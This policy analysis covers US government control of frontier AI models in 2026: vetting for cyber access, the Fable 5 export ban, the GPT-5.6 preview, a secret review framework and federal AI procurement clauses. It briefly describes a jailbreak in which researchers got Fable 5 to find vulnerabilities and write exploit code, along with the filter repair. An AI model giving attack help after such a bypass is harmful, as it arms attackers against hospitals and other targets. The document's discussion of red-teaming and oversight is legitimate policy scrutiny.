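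A supplier can restrict each new model in turn, so defenders who keep updating their systems can stay ahead of attackers, but those who can't update their equipment get no lasting protection. Distillation could shorten the delay before attackers get similar capabilities, and theft of the weights could end it immediately. A delay of a few months probably helps less in biology, because there is no quick remedy for a newly dangerous disease.

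### Who benefits from vetting

The case for vetting is strongest where defenders need to act first. If attackers and defenders get a powerful model on the same day, attackers can use it before most defenders have finished fixing their systems. Giving large software makers access first also helps people outside the programme, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a vulnerability, a small clinic can get the fix through an ordinary update.

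But early access is also commercially valuable, and suppliers decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so their competitors had reason to worry about being left out. Anthropic also chooses which security companies may use Mythos 5.2, the model that now powers Claude Security, its own product for finding and repairing security holes.

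Choosing organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people is sensible if the aim is to prevent the most damage quickly, but it favours large organisations. Price has become less of an obstacle: Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. A small security firm may now find it harder to get approval than to afford access.

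OpenAI's broader programme reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Independent researchers can apply for Blue but generally not for Red, even if their job is finding difficult security holes. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which leaves room for judgement even though the company says it prefers objective criteria.

Governments can add to the unfairness. Under the federal voluntary framework, the US government helps choose the trusted partners that get early access. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that this makes participation a competitive asset. Organisations abroad are at a further disadvantage. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to American organisations, although a hospital in India may run the same software as one in Ohio and face the same attackers.

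Suppliers could make vetting fairer by publishing their main criteria, deciding within a fixed time and giving reasons for refusals. They could also report how many small and foreign organisations they admit. Criminals could use the full criteria to prepare convincing applications, so suppliers could show those only to an independent body that also hears appeals.

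## How does a test result become a decision about release?

Until June 2026, American developers generally decided for themselves when to release a model. Section 3 of President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) set out a process for involving the government. Within a month, officials had forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to hold back a model.

The question for each of these episodes is whether officials based their decision on the model's measured ability and on what they knew about who could use it. If so, they would restrict a model because tests had found a dangerous ability that the wrong people could reach. They would lift the restriction once the risk from that ability, or the access to it, had changed.

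### What the executive order provides

Trump gave officials 60 days to develop the classified benchmark for cyber abilities and the voluntary framework. The NSA director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others before deciding what counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not count as covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

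Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is over the threshold, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days of government access include about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 in the European code of practice, but a developer could offer fewer days.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, although some news reports described it as a review before public release. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. A test result could therefore put a model into restricted release, and the order has no rule for ending that restriction.

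In section 3(c), Trump ruled out using the section to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including export controls. Under the same section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order.

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly or the review was too short. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was more positive, because a mandatory system would also need a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the government made its first big decision on 12 June, before the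 benchmark was due on 1 August.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

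The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

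At 5:21 p.m. that day, a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit for government records. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

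Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the results.

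A jailbreak that reveals something minor might still be a first step towards a serious one. In its short test of Fable 5, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which was arguably a better reason to worry. But neither Anthropic's account nor Sacks's, as Rozenshtein reports it, connects the order to AISI's test.

On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Four days later, Commerce withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a controlled item reaching someone who shouldn't have it. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests,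 Fortune (2026) reported.

In those 18 days, Anthropic changed a filter, which now blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. It doesn't report any change to the model's underlying abilities. A block rate of 99% would not stop a persistent user by itself. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. However, Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts.

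CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the original safeguards too, the ban is harder to explain.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The ban may therefore have ended partly because Anthropic offered more cooperation, which is useful but doesn't make Fable 5 safer.

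An official had also justified the ban by saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which could happen within a few weeks, according to an Axios report that Transformer cited. A temporary limit for that purpose would have been sensible. But the government hasn't shown that it finished the work by 30 June, and it didn't launch GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, until 14 July.

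Evidence about the model's ability clearly had some influence on these decisions, since the government acted after a demonstration and CAISI tested the repair. But the government has published no comparison with other models, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that the demonstration did not justify a recall. The government handled access worse. Foreign intelligence services are among the most dangerous users, but they hide their identities when they sign up. Taken literally, the order barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic who could have helped fix the problem, while still allowing an American criminal to use the model. It also covered Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were on the public model and Anthropic had already vetted Mythos 5's users.

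Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for added ability. It might score high for ease, because asking a model to fix code takes little skill. Officials and suppliers could still disagree about how to weigh the scores, but each could see the basis for the other's judgement.

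### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department had no law written for recalling AI models, so it used export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

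The legal theory depends on what counts as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in California gives controlled designs to a Brazilian colleague, the law can treat that as an export to Brazil. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit this rule best, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's users receive only answers to their prompts, not the model's weights.

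Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this exchange a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't normally cover remote access.

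Commerce could argue that access to a model is a controlled release because users can obtain the technology indirectly, through distillation. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release.

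Another theory is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, because they contain information needed to develop, for example, tools for cyberattacks. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. It would also fit the danger better. But Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the two models as a whole, so it also covered harmless answers, such as help with homework.

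In its letter, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied its ban to people from every foreign country. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law fits the government's concern better, but doesn't settle whether using a model remotely is an export. Sanctions law isn't an easy substitute, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include Fable 5's answers.

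Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while *Harvard Law Review* finds the directive's legal backing novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never settle the question. Even if the legal theory is sound, export law is a clumsy way to control a model. Officials can easily use it to separate Americans from foreigners, but they would have to consider users one by one to separate a hospital's security team from a ransomware gang.

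### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before the launch of GPT-5.6, the White House offices for cyber and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

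OpenAI's own measurements give this description some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, while using about a third as many output tokens. In trials on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't build a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below its Critical threshold. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so it was reasonable to be cautious about a model that came close to it.

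The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. Most of the defenders OpenAI had already vetted for its own programme presumably had to wait for access.

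During the preview, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). A White House official denied any approval, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not detail the changes OpenAI had made during the process.

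Ability and access influenced this decision more than they did in the Fable case. Officials previewed the model before its launch, CAISI tested it during the delay, and the government limited access to named organisations instead of sorting people by nationality. But the government didn't publish what test result would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market. Without that threshold or a list of the changes OpenAI made, outsiders can't tell whether the 13-day preview made the public version safer or mainly gave officials time to satisfy themselves.

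### The secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time. On 3 August, a White House official announced that it was complete but said the administration would not publish it. According to The Next Web, the official said the framework was not classified, but that didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day, the White House met leading AI companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework, a source told Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. What outsiders know about the terms comes mostly from anonymous people whom officials briefed, as reported by Nolan and by Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework:

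| | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Who decides or reviews | NSA director decides what counts | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| State of the model | Under development | As close to launch as possible |
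| Developer's staff | "Insider-risk" protections | Limited access to the model, with detailed logs |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Excluded |

The people briefed said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers therefore can't tell in advance whether a model is covered, and making that clear is one of the main purposes of a threshold.

Testing a model just before launch lets testers examine nearly the same model and safeguards that the public will get. But if the testers find a serious problem, the developer has little time to fix it and a strong reason to argue that it isn't serious. Limiting the developer's staff's access to the model during the review could reduce the risk that someone steals or misuses it, but might also slow down repairs.

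Excluding open-weight models is the hardest choice to justify on the basis of ability and access. The government had some practical reasons, because Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models, and open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones. But if an American company planned to publish the weights of a frontier model, the review wouldn't cover it, even though nobody could reverse the release. Some open-weight developers don't want the exemption because, as Nolan reports, they worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

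Companies that officials didn't brief may also stay out because they don't know the terms, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026).

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework in August and sued them on 1 September. Despite the September agreement, the government withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages) in a letter of 30 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the withholding was lawful.

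The government did have to list what it was withholding, including the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. It withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, warning that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage", although the official in August had called the framework unclassified. The government cited only a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework.

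Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began and more than a month before the framework was finished. The latest is from 17 September, so the government was still clearing partners after the summer's disputes had ended. The government said that the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that suppliers propose candidates from among their customers, which would make it harder for a small hospital with no contract to get early access.

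The list shows that officials consider who gets access, but it doesn't show which test results or criteria they use. Nobody outside the process can tell whether officials would reach the same decision about two equally capable models.

### Is it a licensing system?

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission to act, faces consequences for acting without it, and can find out how to qualify. The June letter required a licence for any export, so Fable 5 was subject to a literal licence requirement for 18 days. The dispute is mainly about the period since then.

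The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the executive order had in effect created an involuntary licensing regime, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The Center for American Progress calls the system the functional equivalent of licensing, because the administration determines the standards, the early users and the release date. The Center imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that secret testing rules violate the rule of law. These organisations have very different politics, so their criticism isn't simply partisan.

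The administration's basic reply is that no law requires companies to get permission, so they remain free to release what they like. One practical argument for its approach is speed, since an "is informed" letter takes effect within hours, while Congress had still not passed a law on frontier releases by December. Another is that classified evidence would be hard to use in an open process. A third is that officials can only make requests or use older laws, because Congress hasn't given any agency the power to approve releases.

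But the lack of a statute doesn't make a request voluntary in practice. On Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the government responded with an order. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later and complied, despite its objections. It may have complied even without the Fable order, since it had already been working with officials on the release. But any developer would have noticed what happened to Anthropic. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the situation in June and July. Whether it still fits depends on what happens to a company that declines a review under the framework, and no such case is public.

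Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. Protect Democracy wants the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria for giving access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The government could also publish how long a review can last and how a company can challenge the result, without revealing which attacks its tests detect.

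Some evidence suggests favouritism, but it isn't conclusive. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But the government soon restricted OpenAI's model too, and OpenAI was not in such a dispute. The government may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of its refusal, or because Fable 5 was already public. Without written criteria, it's hard to rule out either explanation or a grudge.

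The lack of an appeal makes this worse. A company can challenge an export order in court, but if it has agreed to a delay, there may be no order to challenge. Organisations that don't become trusted partners are in an even weaker position, because they may not know that anyone considered them. Just Security also doubts that the largest developers will push for clearer rules, because they can influence officials directly and benefit when smaller rivals can't do the same.

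Anthropic, however, supports giving the government more formal power. In its statement on the June order, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or deter deployment of a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic would benefit from a process that also bound its competitors, and it strongly opposed the first use of such a power against its own model. But its position is consistent, because a company can accept that officials may stop a release and still expect them to show their evidence.

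Such a process would probably have changed the Fable decision. Officials would have had to give Anthropic the Amazon report, and an independent assessor could have checked within days whether weaker models produced the same results. If the danger seemed urgent, officials could have briefly suspended the public model during the check without cutting off Mythos 5's vetted users.

### The request to pause cryptography research

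In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates. A weakness in a widely used method could affect millions of systems at once, and replacing the method can take years.

The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the White House said members of its AI task force and the companies had repeated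 the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Demonstrated ability probably prompted the request, since finding actual weaknesses is better evidence of what a model can do than a benchmark score. The companies knew roughly who had access, and could reduce the risk by limiting who saw the findings. A pause might not have helped much more, because researchers elsewhere could discover the same weaknesses, and stopping work at two companies might delay the search for replacements. Without the technical details, outsiders can't judge whether restricting the findings was enough.

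The NSA's conflicting interests also complicate the request. The agency protects American systems but also breaks codes to collect foreign intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay secret when the public would be better off having it fixed. Executive Order 14409 doesn't resolve that conflict. The framework deals with models before release, but the most sensitive product here was a research finding that the companies might never publish or put into a model.

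The meeting on 3 December was about an accord between the administration and AI companies. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The steps CNA lists concern company boards, audits and model behaviour, and don't include a procedure for deciding who may see a dangerous discovery.

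## What can a government demand as a customer?

Even without a law that lets officials block a release, a government can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier accepts its conditions. It can demand the right to test the model, to be told about changes and security incidents, to control its own data and to stop using the product. In 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies order from, wrote a standard AI clause, and the Department of Defense demanded the freedom to use models for anything lawful. Most of these terms protect the government as a buyer, and a few could make harm to the public more likely.

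### Ordinary contracts and other transactions

The value of a promise in a contract depends on what each side can do when the other breaks it. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. Under it, the government has powers that few private customers have, such as ordering changes to the work or ending a contract it no longer wants (termination for convenience). A contractor that objects usually has to keep working and file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. If it wins, it normally gets money months or years later.

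The Department of Defense also buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, such as its 2025 prototype agreement with Anthropic. Congress authorised these agreements largely so that the department could get research and prototypes from companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. Tillipman explains that neither the Federal Acquisition Regulation nor the Contract Disputes Act governs them, so the two sides have only the remedies they negotiate, within the limits of federal law. They can choose to copy the ordinary disputes procedure into the agreement.

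Suppose an agreement forbids an agency from using a model to track protesters, and the supplier discovers that the agency is doing it. Under an ordinary contract, the supplier would probably have to keep the service running while it pursued a claim. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it could block that use immediately if it had negotiated the right to. If it hadn't, it might have neither that right nor the ordinary claims procedure. And if the agency got the model through an integrator, the developer might have to rely on its contract with the integrator.

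Other transactions therefore suit a supplier that has good lawyers and a product the government badly wants. They also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a published promise can be enforced, because the remedies are in unpublished parts of the agreement.

### How GSA's clause changed

GSA shared the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) with industry on 6 March 2026, a week after the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they could presumably have left trained refusals in place but would have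 had to switch off filters that enforced their own rules.

This draft would have applied the same terms regardless of what a model could do or who would use it. A parks agency's office assistant would have been under the same ban on refusals as a government cyber team's tool. The draft might still have allowed a filter that stops a curious or dishonest employee from getting help with a biological weapon, because such a request is rarely lawful. But many dangerous requests are lawful when the right person makes them, and a filter often can't identify the user.

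Industry objected strongly. One contracting lawyer called it "jaw-dropping" that the draft put the government's terms above suppliers' own, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. On 17 June, GSA published a new draft without the broad licence or the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that, under this draft, the government could use a model only for the purposes in the contract and could demand only its commercially available features. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, after receiving more than 75 further comments. The law firm comparison in Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) does not list the licence or the ban as returning, though the final clause still overrides suppliers'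 commercial agreements.

The three versions differ in several other ways:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that a contractor provides, or uses in its work for the government | Language models that process government data, with some exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models | Similar preference, with exemptions for some open models |
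| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractors must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Other firms in the supply chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
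| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The political terms come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which directs agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Ferraro (2025) notes in *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the White House budget office's guidance exempts national security systems. GSA could soften the requirement but not drop the underlying order, and contractors must still supply documents about their neutrality testing on request.

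### A deviation instead of a regulation

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own published regulations for a whole category of contracts. The clause took effect on 19 October. In the memo authorising these deviations, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026) tells contracting staff to follow the new text in place of the codified regulation. Formal rulemaking, with a full public comment period, comes afterwards. Until then, a deviation stays in force unless GSA rescinds it.

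Staff must use a deviation in solicitations issued on or after its effective date and may use it in earlier ones. They can also add it to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something of value in return. GSA plans to add the clause to the Federal Supply Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, through mass modifications, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Some agencies may therefore use the same model under the old and new terms for a while.

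### Testing, notice and suspension

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". "Other factors" is broad enough to include cyber or biological abilities. In the March draft, the government could run these tests at any time on the system as configured for its own staff, and suppliers had to provide tools for running them. Such tests are useful for continuously checking the government's version, but they don't show how the public version behaves or what the model could do for someone who stole the weights.

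CAISI, which formed a partnership with GSA in March 2026, could fill part of this gap. It already tests models with reduced safeguards. If a buyer also had test results for the version its staff use, it could compare what the model can do with what staff can get it to do. An agency could then pay for a cyber tool's full abilities for its security team and have the supplier switch them off for everyone else. The March draft let the government give access to any "authorized Government personnel and contractors" without asking which abilities they needed.

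The test for ideological content is easier to abuse. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, approves of testing for bias but worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The government can also suspend use of a model at any time, so a supplier might soften its model's political answers to avoid losing business. The June draft gave suppliers more protection against termination by requiring written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem before the government could recover costs (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*).

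Unconditional suspension is useful when a tester finds that a model can leak files or take actions nobody asked for, because an official shouldn't have to prove a breach of contract before switching the model off. Publishing the reason for each suspension would make it harder to use the power for political ends.

Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the model perform worse or less truthfully. This part of the clause is the closest to safety regulation. Anthropic loosened the cyber filters on its public model in September, for example, and a contractor selling that model to an agency would probably have to report such a change. In the earlier drafts, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, so an agency could have used a weakened model for a week or more before hearing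 about it. A contractor that only resells a model might not find out about a change unless its own agreement required the developer to tell it.

According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, and have five business days to pass on a developer's notice that it is withdrawing one. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause once they know of it, and the same time to report a security incident that may affect government data. After reporting an incident, they must send daily updates until they resolve it.

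The incident rule requires contractors to report only incidents that put government data at risk. If criminals used the same model to attack a hospital without threatening that data, a contractor would not have to report it under this rule.

### Data, exit and the cost of leaving

The clause's longest-standing concern is data. The government owns what its staff put into the model and what comes out, and suppliers can't train models on either without express permission. Suppliers must also keep this data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. The final clause also covers "government usage context", which is information generated by officials' use of a model that could reveal non-public activities. An example might be a log showing that a military office had started asking about one foreign port, even if no single question was secret.

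These rules can conflict with a supplier's monitoring for misuse. GSA's March draft called for "eyes off" handling, which would let people at the supplier look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and would require a log of each access. This protects confidential information but makes misuse harder to spot. Automated checks on the government's own computers, like those Anthropic plans for business customers, could help detect misuse while keeping the data confidential.

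The clause also makes it easier to leave a supplier. Contractors must support the export of government data in open or standard formats and avoid restrictions that seriously hinder a move to another service. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor pays decommissioning costs only up to a quarter of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, it would owe at most $500,000. Suppliers can plan for that figure, but if replacing the system cost the agency $1 million, taxpayers would pay the remaining $500,000. An agency that uses a model in its daily work may therefore tolerate a problem even though it has the legal right to end the contract.

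To support human oversight, a system whose model reasons in steps or acts as an agent also has to give officials a summary of the steps it recorded. MeriTalk notes that this doesn't include an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. If an agency wrongly refused someone a benefit and let them see the summary, they might still learn which documents the system consulted.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

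The June draft put obligations on model developers even if they never saw government data. That made little sense for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights may not know that a contractor has downloaded them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned the rule would exclude such models from government contracts, while Palantir objected to contractors being held responsible for models they don't control. GSA largely accepted the first point and applied the obligations to whoever handles the data.

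The final clause distinguishes open-weight models from "fully open" ones, whose developers also publish the architecture, code and training data. Contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign ownership and control down to fully open models or open-source components, but models with only published weights aren't exempt. This makes some sense because outsiders can check a fully open model's training data for deliberate manipulation. However, few of the most capable downloadable models are fully open, and there might be no obligations to pass down to an open-weight developer that never handles government data. Contracting officers will have to work out what the lack of an exemption means in practice.

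GSA thus prefers American models without banning all others. The Republican chairs of two House committees want to go further. In a report on 20 November 2026, they recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They warned that companies building on Chinese models now would need years to remove them. Their examples of American users included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor.

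A contractor can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to China, so the usual worry about foreign online services mostly doesn't apply. The weights could still contain hidden flaws or produce slanted answers, and a contractor might come to depend on a developer in a rival state for improvements. Tests can find some of these problems but can't rule them all out, so there is some case for a ban in military systems or power grids. For a contractor that summarises public documents, the same ban would do more harm than it was likely to prevent. A ban also wouldn't stop criminals from downloading a dangerous model.

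### The "any lawful use" policy

GSA abandoned the idea of a licence for any lawful purpose, but the Department of Defense did not. Hegseth's January 2026 memo required "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so a supplier could agree to any lawful use in its contract and still not comply if its filters refused some requests.

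The department has a reasonable case for some of this. A commander can't rely on a tool that might refuse during an operation, and elected officials and courts have a better claim than a company to decide what soldiers may do. But lawyers may disagree about what is "lawful", including how older surveillance laws apply to a model that can combine millions of records. The department would usually make that judgement itself, in secret and before any court considered it. In the same memo, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", so the department is accepting some risk of models behaving badly in exchange for speed.

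According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the memorandum also orders "termination for default or for convenience" of agreements with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The version of that alert republished by Mondaq (2026) gives the trigger for termination as a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy.

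When a government terminates an ordinary contract for convenience, the supplier can usually recover the cost of the work it has done. Termination for default means that the supplier failed to perform. It may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, and it can find later contracts harder to win.

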